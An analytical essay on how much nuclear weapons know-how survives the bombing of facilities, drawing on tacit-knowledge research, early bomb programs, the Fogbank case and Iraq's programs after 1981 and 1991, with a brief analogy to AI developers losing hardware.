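# Does nuclear know-how survive bombing? Latency after physical destruction, and what it implies for AI hardware

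## What does bombing a nuclear program destroy, and what does it leave?

A nuclear weapons program is an industrial project that turns uranium ore into material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and builds the device that sets the reaction off. Several governments have attacked programs they believed had this aim. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and a US-led coalition struck Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Iran says its program is peaceful. The attacks wrecked buildings and machines, but most of the people who had designed and run them survived and kept their knowledge. Officials and scholars disagree about how much those people can help a state start again. The same question arises for artificial intelligence, because a developer could lose its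 data centers but keep its researchers, methods and model weights (the file of numbers that holds what an AI model learned in training).

### From ore to weapon

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium-235, the form that splits easily, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. A mill refines uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a chemical plant converts the yellowcake into a gas. Centrifuges then spin the gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them. Power reactors run on uranium enriched up to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched above 90%, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026).

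Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. Ignoring losses, centrifuges must remove 860 of the other atoms to reach 5% uranium-235, about 128 more to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%. A state with a stock at 60% has therefore done nearly all of the enrichment for a weapon.

Plutonium is made differently. A reactor irradiates uranium fuel, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically. The Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007 hit reactors, which are part of this process.

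A state must then turn whichever material it has into a working, deliverable weapon. This stage, called weaponization, includes making the metal core, the explosives and electronics around it, and a warhead small enough for a missile.

### Five stocks

A program holds its capability in five stocks: facilities, specialized equipment, nuclear material, documents, and people with their organizations. Bombs affect them very unequally.

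Facilities are the most exposed. A reactor or an enrichment hall cannot move, and satellites can usually see it. Building deep underground is the main protection, but it does not make a facility safe from attack. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* records that the United States used the largest bomb in its conventional arsenal for the first time when it struck Fordow, Iran's deeply buried enrichment plant. Rebuilding takes money, construction crews and, if the state is being watched, secrecy, and a second strike can undo it. But the replacement need not resemble the original. A report that NDTV carried in June 2025 pointed out that a secret enrichment site could fit into a building as inconspicuous as a warehouse.

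Bombing that destroys a hall usually destroys the equipment inside, though machines stored elsewhere survive. Equipment can also be destroyed without damaging the building. Stuxnet, a computer virus that Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* describes as a joint US-Israeli weapon, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by spinning them beyond their tolerances. A state can make or buy replacements, but export controls, scarce materials, faulty batches and the loss of the workshops that made the parts all slow this down.

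Nuclear material is compact and easy to move. Fox News' *Strikes may set Iran back — but likely won't end nuclear program* reported in March 2026 that analysts believe Iran kept highly enriched uranium deep underground in relatively mobile containers. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, that it would move its material if attacked, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. Bombing can also bury a stock without destroying it, which delays the state only until it digs the material out. Replacing a destroyed stock is much harder, because the state has to repeat months or years of centrifuge work, and the same attack may have disabled its enrichment plants.

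Documents include drawings, test records, manuals and software. A fire can destroy the papers in one building, but the loss is trivial if there are copies in another. Even a large theft, like Israel's removal of 110,000 documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, deprives the owner only of what nobody had copied. Surviving staff must reconstruct any uncopied material from memory and new experiments.

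A strike on a plant at night is unlikely to kill many of its staff, because most of them are at home, so an attacker who wants to kill them has to target them directly. A state that loses them can replace them only through education and practice, which can be slow. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), writes that US laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. Carrigan, in *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), found that many states shortened the process by sending their first generation of nuclear scientists to foreign laboratories, but those laboratories may turn away scientists from a state under suspicion. A program also needs an organization that can pay the staff, manage a large construction project and keep suppliers delivering. That organization can dissolve without a single death, when salaries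 stop or when its best people retire, emigrate or take other work.

The boundaries between these stocks shift over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but engineers later built that skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. A bomb that destroys such a machine also destroys skill that the staff may no longer have.

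How vulnerable a nuclear program is to bombing also depends on the step. Enrichment at scale needs halls full of machines. Much weaponization work uses small, movable equipment and no fissile material, and is nearly impossible to detect from the air, according to The Cipher Brief. Bombing therefore tends to damage the production of fissile material most and design work least.

### Know-how, latency and reconstitution

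Know-how is everything that people must know and be able to do to make something work. Drawing on the sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, Carrigan divides it into explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, such as a bread recipe, can be put into words or symbols, so people can store, copy and send it without sending a person. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." A baker who feels that the dough needs another five minutes has tacit knowledge, and an apprentice picks it up by working next to the baker.

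Knowledge that has to be learned through experience can sometimes be written down afterward. Carrigan reports that Iranian engineers lost many centrifuges before they discovered that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor. The instruction to wear gloves is short enough to fit on a sign, but no manual in Iran could include it until someone had worked out that it was needed.

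Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to make them if it decides to, and analysts usually express it as a length of time. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan asks how quickly a government could develop a weapon if it chose to. *Nuclear Weapons Latency* instead measures the expected time to a deliverable weapon given the state's motives and intentions, so a state that could build a weapon but has little desire for one is rated as far from having it. Sagan's definition is more useful for judging a bombing, because an attack can reduce a state's ability to build a weapon while increasing its desire for one.

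Reconstitution means rebuilding a program after someone has destroyed, dismantled or stopped it. The rebuilt program may be smaller, use different equipment and be hidden at a new site.

### Three claims that people run together

After a strike, commentators often say that a program "survived" or that a state "can rebuild", and the words cover three separate claims.

The weakest claim about a bombed nuclear program is that the knowledge survives, which is true if the experts are alive and the files are intact. A stronger claim is that the state could rebuild, which also requires money, materials, machines, a place to work, and enough time without another attack or an inspection. The strongest claim is that the state will rebuild, which depends on its leaders' decision as well as its capability. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) studies countries such as Brazil, Germany and Japan,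 which have the technology to build nuclear weapons and choose not to.

In March 2026, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran still had the knowledge and industrial ability to rebuild its enrichment capacity, according to CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*. In October he saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, as the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported. Both statements can be true, since a country can be able to rebuild without doing so. But the second does not establish that Iran has not rebuilt, because the agency has had no access to the bombed sites and Iran could be working at a hidden site instead of repairing them.

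The opposite mistake is to treat a surviving motive as a surviving capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that military action cannot eliminate knowledge, dispersed materials or the strategic drivers of weapons development. All three may outlast a strike, but they affect rebuilding differently. Surviving material shortens the work, and knowledge shortens it only under certain conditions, while a motive gives a state a reason to begin.

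### Why the slowest step sets the date

An invented case illustrates those conditions. A strike destroys a state's only enrichment plant. New buildings will take 2 years and new machines 3. If the old staff are dead, training their successors will take 1 year. All three jobs begin on the same day, and the plant can open when the last of them is finished, after 3 years. It would open no sooner if every engineer had survived, because it would still need the machines.

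Now suppose training takes 8 years. The plant then opens after 8 years without the old staff and after 3 with them, so their survival saves 5 years. In general, if replacing the buildings, machines and staff takes *b*, *m* and *s* years, and the work runs in parallel, rebuilding takes the largest of the three. Surviving staff save *s* minus the larger of *b* and *m*, or nothing if that is negative.

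This simple version understates the value of experts, because making the machines takes experts. If work on the machines cannot start until new staff are trained, the training time adds to the building time, so even staff who can be trained quickly are worth keeping.

| Time to train new staff | Work on machines | Opens without old staff | Opens with old staff | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
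| 1 year | starts at once | 3 years | 3 years | 0 |
| 8 years | starts at once | 8 years | 3 years | 5 |
| 1 year | waits for trained staff | 4 years | 3 years | 1 |
| 8 years | waits for trained staff | 11 years | 3 years | 8 |

Real programs mix both patterns. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats the whole path from ore to assembled weapon as a network of linked tasks and uses project management tools to estimate the earliest possible finish. Extra resources bring that date forward when they go to the critical tasks, which hold up everything else. The paper also estimates how long the project takes when a state can skip steps, for instance because it has stolen highly enriched uranium metal. Enriched material that survives a bombing also shortens the project.

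US estimates for Iran follow this logic. Under the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and US intelligence estimated at the time that weaponization would also take a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that the total was about one year, not two, because the estimate assumed Iran could do both at once. By 2022 Iran had far more centrifuges and a more highly enriched stockpile, and the estimate for producing the uranium had fallen to as little as one week, while the State Department still estimated about a year for weaponization.

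On those figures, weaponization had become the slowest step, so a strike that only added ten months to the production of material would not have delayed the first weapon. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that Iran would produce material and work on weaponization in parallel, which cannot hold to the very end because the core can't be made without the uranium. It also depends on the one-year figure for weaponization. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months". If weaponization took less time, the same ten months would have delayed the first weapon.

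### "You cannot bomb knowledge", and the reply

Many officials and nuclear experts believe that force can delay a determined state but cannot stop it, NDTV reported after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025. In *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025), an analyst at RUSI, a British defense institute, said that even wrecking the infrastructure and killing scientists would not destroy "the latent knowledge that exists in the country". Iran's delegation to the IAEA's board also said in September 2026 that no amount of force could destroy its capabilities, according to Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, and a government under attack has a strong incentive to call the attacks futile.

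Stronger evidence comes from State Department officials. They judged that if Iran had returned to the limits of the 2015 deal and cut back its hardware, it would still have needed less than the original year to produce the material for a bomb, because it had learned to operate more advanced centrifuges. One Western official made a much stronger claim in the report that NDTV carried, saying that if Iran started from scratch in two years' time, it would need only a few months to get back to where it had been. That forecast assumes that buildings and machines can be replaced quickly, but the official did not explain why they could be.

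The best-known version of this reply comes from Benjamin Netanyahu's speech to the US Congress, printed in the Congressional Record as *Joint Meeting to Hear an Address by His Excellency Binyamin Netanyahu* (2015): "nuclear know-how without nuclear infrastructure doesn't get you very much." He said that a racing driver without a car cannot drive. He was arguing for a stricter deal that would dismantle more of Iran's program, but the point applies equally to bombing. Wald, in the *Breakthrough Journal*, gives a reason to take it seriously, which is that atomic weapons are 1940s technology and getting the material is now harder than the physics. If so, experts are plentiful relative to the material they need, and their survival preserves little of the program.

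The comparison with the driver is incomplete, though, because a nuclear program also employs the people who build its equipment. A mechanic without a car is better off than a driver without one, provided there are parts and a garage. The Hudson Institute came close to this point in 2015 when it suggested reading Netanyahu's "infrastructure" to include a nation's industry, economy and technological culture. That reading makes the reply more plausible, but it also implies that bombing is less effective, because air strikes on nuclear sites leave most of that broader infrastructure standing. The reply is then strongest when applied to a state that has little industry of its own or that sanctions and inspections have cut off from suppliers.

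It also argues that skills fade without practice, as a driver's do after ten years away from a car. Explicit knowledge can be written down and stored, but if the skills that matter are tacit, experts without machines to work on may slowly lose the advantage that their survival gave them.

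## How much nuclear know-how lives in people rather than documents?

Whether surviving experts keep their advantage depends on how much of their knowledge was ever written down. The best-known argument that much of it was not is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which MacKenzie reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The two sociologists were writing about disarmament, not bombing. They argued that people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons, in a limited sense, by going long enough without making any. They were replying to a group of prominent US defense scholars who had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

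### The argument for uninvention

The argument has three premises:

1. Designing and making a nuclear weapon takes judgment that people gain by practice and that nobody has fully written down.
2. Newcomers acquire this judgment from experienced people, mostly by working next to them.
3. Skills fade when people stop using them, and die out when nobody teaches a new generation.

If all three are true, a long enough halt would leave a state unable to make the weapons it once made, even if it had kept every drawing and a few old warheads. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that two generations might be long enough. The state could recover the ability, but it would have to reinvent part of it, which might be no easier than the first time because no complete set of instructions exists.

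US designers still needed judgment in the late 1980s, even though their computer programs ran from 100,000 to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi heard this in interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, almost all of them American. The programs left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, so the laboratories adjusted them to match the results of nuclear tests. Designers called a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured explosive power. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and they could not tell why. A designer had to know which parts of a program to trust, and learned this over years of comparing calculations with tests. One designer tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook but failed because the craft was "too dynamic."

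The factories also relied on designers' judgment. Discarding or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much, so the factories reported the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, one of the two US laboratories that design nuclear explosives, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

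Few people could do this work. The interviewees said that full training took perhaps ten years, which agrees with Dennis's figure, and that a physicist became useful after five. One of them counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from about eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy for the late 1980s, and Dennis gives fifty for the height of the Cold War. The number evidently depends on who counts as fully experienced, but on any of these counts, fewer than a hundred people held the design judgment behind the entire US arsenal. They also held it jointly, since younger designers took their results to senior colleagues, and other designers criticized every design at length before it went into production.

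These witnesses had an interest in what they said, because the United States was debating a ban on nuclear tests, and designers who insisted that only tests could train their successors were also defending their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs, did not claim that the programs were enough.

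A bigger problem is that most of the interviewees had worked only on advanced warheads, which are compact and sensitive to small changes. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a larger, simpler bomb is less sensitive to such changes, and that the role of judgment in designing one is more open to dispute. A state seeking its first weapon may settle for the simpler kind, although a missile warhead cannot be very large.

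### Builders who had the plans

The history of copying nuclear weapons provides evidence that does not depend on designers' own accounts. If written plans were enough, a state that had them should have been able to skip most of the first builders' work.

That work was far greater than the first builders expected. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. Most of the rest came from engineering problems that had looked trivial to people who understood the physics.

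The Soviet Union received the results of this work on paper. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb project, chose to copy it because that seemed safer than using his own team's design. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton asked for 70 people to staff his design center, which an official questioned as too many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his scientists had to repeat the calculations and experiments. But it gave them the confidence to drop some approaches the Americans had pursued in parallel.

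Britain had documents and also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After a US law ended the cooperation in 1946, these scientists helped write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components clearly, but none of them knew how to do everything the Americans had done, and their knowledge of how to work plutonium metal was sketchy. In 1944 planners had expected the whole British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the program employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Britain tested its first bomb that year, five years after starting.

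Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, which is odd if people carry the crucial knowledge. This was partly a matter of priority, since Stalin gave his scientists whatever they needed, while Britain had less to spend on plutonium and other branches of its government were slow to release skilled staff. But the British group had also been only a small part of the team that built the first bomb, and much of what it lacked was in the heads of Americans who had worked on other parts of the project.

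MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the length of the early programs:

| Program | Help with weapon design | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | British scientists at Los Alamos | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description from a spy | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Former Los Alamos staff and their manual | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
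| China | Shredded but legible papers that Soviet advisers left behind | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |

The table cannot establish that help with design saved no time, though it seems to show this. Every one of these states was also building the plants that made its fissile material. If material was the slowest step, good plans could have removed a great deal of design work without making the test any earlier. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognize this problem and refuse to say how many months or years it takes to design a weapon. The amount of work that the Soviet and British teams had to repeat is better evidence than the dates.

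The US government opened the Livermore laboratory in September 1952. Its staff had access to Los Alamos's documents and could draw on the national stock of fissile material. But the laboratory's first two tests, on March 31 and April 11, 1953, both failed, and the first was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in April 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected power. The laboratory's first success came in March 1955.

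Livermore's failures show that documents about one design do not equip a new team to build a different one. Dennis draws a broader conclusion from them, that access to classified documents does little to help people who have never built a weapon. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying a new material, so its team might have succeeded if it had followed the documents. The foreign programs all appear to have succeeded on their first test, though several had less information to work from. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view. A large and careful staff can apparently make up for missing experience if it has enough time.

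Pakistan's bomb program is the closest thing to a test of how much a finished design helps. US officials have said that China gave Pakistan detailed plans for a bomb, reportedly one that China had exploded in 1966. Dennis, relying on news reports, writes that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Pakistan still needed several years to master the explosive system, and one US official said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." Dennis concludes that China's help did little to speed up Pakistan's program. But both governments kept their work secret, so outsiders can't say how long Pakistan would have taken without the plans.

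### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 Livermore tested how far newcomers could get in designing a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the project, which the laboratory called the Nth Country Experiment because US officials wanted to know how many more countries could get the bomb. Livermore chose three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. Much of what they needed was in material the US government had released to promote civilian nuclear energy.

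The three worked part-time for three years. When they wanted to run a test, they gave a written description to an intermediary. Weapons designers, whose names they never learned, calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. The team submitted a design in 1967. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told them that their bomb, if built, would have been roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

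This is good evidence that capable physicists can produce a basic design without a mentor. It is much weaker evidence about building a weapon, because the team never built its design and so did not have to obtain fissile material, make parts to the necessary precision or manage a staff of thousands. Experienced designers also answered the team's questions, so their judgment went into the answers. A new nuclear state working alone would have to carry out the tests itself and interpret imperfect measurements. Nautilus concludes that fissile material, not scientific know-how, was the limiting factor. That may be right about the physics, but the experiment left out the engineering, where the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble.

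Equipment can also replace experience, as the machine for copying DNA did. According to Dennis, laboratories in the 1930s often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without someone trained by its inventor, but today a company can buy an accelerator. Similarly, MacKenzie and Spinardi note that by the mid-1990s anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the US weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s.

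Iraq's nuclear program offers evidence of how far purchases can go. Before the 1991 war, Iraq had searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained useful computer programs and bought specialized equipment from firms in at least seven countries. The program had been running since about the mid-1970s, but Iraq had no weapon and had not settled on a practical design. It had money and determination, but the equipment it bought did not make up for a shortage of skilled people, which held back both uranium enrichment and design work. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor in 1981 also cost the program time, so missing skill does not explain all of the slow progress.

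### How much does missing skill matter?

Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower", meaning that it delays a nuclear weapons program but doesn't stop it. A program without this knowledge is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. But a government that makes the bomb a priority, and that has time, money and a civilian nuclear power program, will be hard to stop, and Dennis gives North Korea as an example. He still thinks the delay is valuable because it gives other governments time for diplomacy and economic pressure.

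MacKenzie and Spinardi's own qualifications support a similar conclusion. Later builders know that a bomb is possible, which one of the Nth Country physicists called the team's big advantage over the wartime scientists. They also know which materials and general designs have worked, so they can avoid spending money on several at once. They can learn some relevant skills elsewhere, since engineers at nuclear power plants gain experience with fissile materials, and some military and civilian work with explosives requires similar precision. Lastly, every well-documented program aimed at a sophisticated arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi consider it possible but unproven that a state content with a crude weapon could skip much of the work.

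Tacit knowledge probably matters more for some steps than for others. Four countries are known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did so faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as a sign that tacit knowledge matters more for the first weapon than for later ones.

The cases support the view that nuclear know-how lives partly in people. A new team can get a basic design from documents and public science, but it still has to do the long engineering work of making the parts and getting them to work together. People who have done that work before can do it again with fewer mistakes. How many years their experience saves is unknown, because no two programs have differed only in whether they had such people.

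### How a capability decays

Retirement is the simplest cause of loss, and it can leave a country unable to train replacements while some of its experts are still working. Suppose a country has fifty trained designers, evenly spread between zero and thirty years from retirement, and stops training new ones. About 33 are still working after ten years, about 17 after twenty, and none after thirty. If an apprentice needs ten years alongside an expert, the country has to resume training by year twenty. After that, all the remaining designers will retire before a new apprentice could finish. Retired designers could come back to help, which would postpone the deadline, but those still working may also be losing skill, which would make it earlier.

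People who stop practicing may not notice that they are getting worse. The United States suspended nuclear tests for about three years from 1958, and some senior staff left the laboratories. Interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the designers who remained came to trust their computer programs more. The laboratories learned only from a test after the suspension that they had badly underestimated how aging affected their weapons. The finding cast doubt on much of the arsenal.

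Suppliers disappear as well. When a firm closes or drops a product, or a new safety rule forbids a material, the plant has to find a substitute, which is never exactly the same as the original. Only someone who knows why the original worked can decide whether the difference matters, and that person may have retired by then.

The United States met several of these problems when it tried to remake a material code-named Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, needed it to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the agency realized it no longer had the knowledge, expertise or facilities to make Fogbank. The agency planned to build a new plant early, practice in an existing pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late,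 and the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned. It completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year later than planned, after spending $69 million on the production problems. An official later told the Los Angeles Times, for *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, that the agency had solved all of these problems.

Fogbank shows that even the country with the longest experience of making nuclear weapons can lose the knowledge needed to make part of one. It is less useful for measuring how much harm such a loss does. GAO put much of the blame on management, including an unrealistic construction schedule, disputes over safety rules and a program manager who had no authority over the building work. The United States would also have needed a plant even if it had still known the process. The loss was reversible, at least for a rich government with intact laboratories and no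 enemy bombing them. It recovered the skill, and its warhead was a year late.

The US experience since 1992, when Congress cut off money for nuclear tests, is also the closest thing to a trial of the uninvention thesis. The anthropologist Laura McNamara observed weapons scientists at Los Alamos for six years and reported in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) that many of them feared the loss MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted. One engineer joked that he and his colleagues were dinosaurs, and another asked her how to save a dying culture. Nevertheless, nearly fifteen years after the last test, she judged the US weapons programs "remarkably healthy." Many of the most experienced designers had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal.

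McNamara argues that MacKenzie and Spinardi defined the problem too narrowly by treating tacit knowledge as a set of skills that pass from one person to the next. In her view, a community also sustains knowledge through its shared identity and its belief that the work matters, and such a community can develop new methods when it loses the old ones. The laboratories turned to simulation and small-scale experiments, and Gusterson (2005) describes them using these to train a new generation to maintain devices they could not test. He also found that choosing a new glue for an aging weapon could frighten a design team.

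Her objection weakens the thesis but does not refute it. Fifteen years is much less than two generations. The US government was also paying the laboratories several billion dollars a year, so work on the weapons had changed but never stopped. And confidence in an untested arsenal does not prove that it works, as the designers of 1958 found out. Other states can likewise preserve much of their know-how without full practice if they keep the community together and give it related work.

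### What a strike interrupts

If the staff survive, a state whose nuclear sites have been bombed is better placed than the Soviet Union and Britain were when they tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had a description of the bomb, and Britain had some of the people who had worked on it. The bombed state still has its own team, whose members are used to working together and know the faults of their equipment. Such a team is the hardest part of a nuclear program to copy, and no foreign supplier could easily replace it.

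But a nuclear plant is also where its operators practice. If it is destroyed, they cannot run the machines, trace faults or show a newcomer what a failing centrifuge sounds like. Weapons designers depend less on large sites, so they can continue more of their work.

The damage to skills depends on how long the interruption lasts. If a new plant opens after three years, few experts will have retired, and those who build it will have practiced many of their skills while doing so. Serious decay is more likely if sanctions, inspections or repeated strikes prevent rebuilding for ten years or more, which is closer to the position of Iraq's experts after 1991. Over that long a gap, much of the know-how will be lost unless the government can keep its specialists together and in related work.

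## Why did Iraq's surviving experts build a program after 1981 but not after 1991?

Israel destroyed one Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and by early 1991 Iraq had several thousand people working to enrich uranium and design a bomb. After the much larger attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq never rebuilt its weapons program, even though the government tried to keep its nuclear specialists together and in related work. Most of them stayed in the country, and some kept documents and parts at home.

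The periods after 1981 and after 1991 are the closest thing to a repeated trial of what surviving experts can do, because they involve the same country, the same leader and some of the same scientists. Most of the evidence about the second period comes from *Nuclear*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons.

### Was there a weapons program before the raid?

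In the mid-1970s France agreed to supply a research reactor, Osirak, to Iraq's main nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it on June 7, 1981, before it had run. They left two Italian-equipped facilities standing: a laboratory for research on separating plutonium and a plant that could make uranium targets for a reactor to irradiate. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) reports that Iraq later used both, together with an older Soviet-supplied reactor, to produce some plutonium.

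Iraq always meant to make plutonium in Osirak and planned to pull hidden uranium targets out of the reactor before each inspection, according to David Albright, a former weapons inspector, and Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who says he wrote the original plan for a weapons program in the early 1970s. Saddam Hussein also spoke openly about his aims. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, quotes him describing the reactor's purchase in 1975 as "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon."

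Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and concluded instead that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist." Her policy brief for International Security, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq would need that know-how if it later acquired a more suitable reactor that inspectors did not watch. Another Iraqi nuclear scientist, Imad Khadduri, also dates the start of the weapons program to after the raid, though Reiter thinks this probably overstates the case.

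Osirak's design gives some support to Braut-Hegghammer. Estimates of how much plutonium it could have made ranged from about 1 kilogram a year, the CIA's estimate, to about 8, Israel's. Even a sophisticated weapon needs about 5. Albright and Hamza wrote that Iraqi teams had calculated 5 to 7 kilograms, but Reiter, drawing partly on later work by Albright, puts the Iraqi estimate at roughly 2. Secretly making enough for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site every day. France also supplied the fuel, so it could have stopped the reactor if it had caught Iraq cheating.

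Hamza is also a disputed witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programs until he defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar", and Albright himself later concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Two former senior US officials defended him.

The accounts conflict less if we distinguish an ambition from a program, because a government can want a weapon, and train people with that in mind, before it sets up an organization to build one. Iraq had the ambition and the people by 1981. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that it didn't yet have the program, then strictly speaking Iraq started one after the raid rather than reconstituting one. The people had survived, and the raid gave Saddam a reason to put them to work on a bomb.

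### From a reactor to enrichment

In September 1981, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom the government had jailed in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. According to Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and that the goal was now to build a nuclear weapon in secret. Iraq also tried to buy another reactor, but by 1985 had realized it couldn't.

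Enrichment became the main route. In January 1982 the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission set up an office to study it, with at most several hundred staff, drawn largely from the commission. Iraqi evaluators had ranked the enrichment methods in 1981. Their first choice was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly, so it can be collected separately. Their second was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. They considered centrifuges too difficult.

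The former reactor staff already knew how to handle uranium and radioactive material, and that experience seems to have carried over well. Iraqi chemists developed processes for purifying and converting uranium at Tuwaitha, then adapted them for production at other sites. When the 1991 war began, all the conversion and purification lines that Iraq later declared at Tuwaitha were working, as were those at the plant near Mosul that supplied the electromagnetic program.

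The enrichment machines were much harder to build. Iraq began building its first electromagnetic plant, at Tarmiya, in 1987, and planned to produce 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year there. By August 1990 the plant was at least a year behind schedule, and the team still had trouble with its vacuum technology and the devices that produce the beam. In early 1991 Tarmiya was making micrograms. A separate project to enrich uranium with lasers ran from 1981 to 1988. It enriched sulfur, but its scientists could not confirm that they had ever separated uranium. Their leader concluded that Iraq lacked the industry for the method and could not buy the equipment.

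The diffusion project also went badly, and in 1987 its team began developing centrifuges at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. The team made slow progress until August 1988, when German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad. The Iraqis immediately copied them. More engineers followed with documents based on the technology of Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. Iraq also signed contracts with European firms for critical equipment and the technology to make key components. By June 1990 the team had built four centrifuges of two types and tested one with uranium gas.

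Inspectors later described this foreign help as key to the centrifuge program. Its importance shows how little of this skill the survivors of 1981 had started with. It is unclear whether the documents or the engineers mattered more, because Iraq received both, along with equipment. Even with the help, Iraq was running only one machine on a test stand when the war began, far short of the 1,000-machine plant it wanted.

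Work on the weapon started later, in the mid-1980s. A 1988 plan called for a first weapon by the summer of 1991. The design closest to completion was about 120 centimeters across, too wide for Iraq's missile, which could carry one of only 70 to 80 centimeters. Scientists had cast some small pieces of uranium metal, but these contained gaps and impurities.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's government ordered scientists to build one weapon within six months by extracting highly enriched uranium from the fuel of Iraq's research reactors and enriching part of it further. They were several months behind schedule when the bombing began in January 1991.

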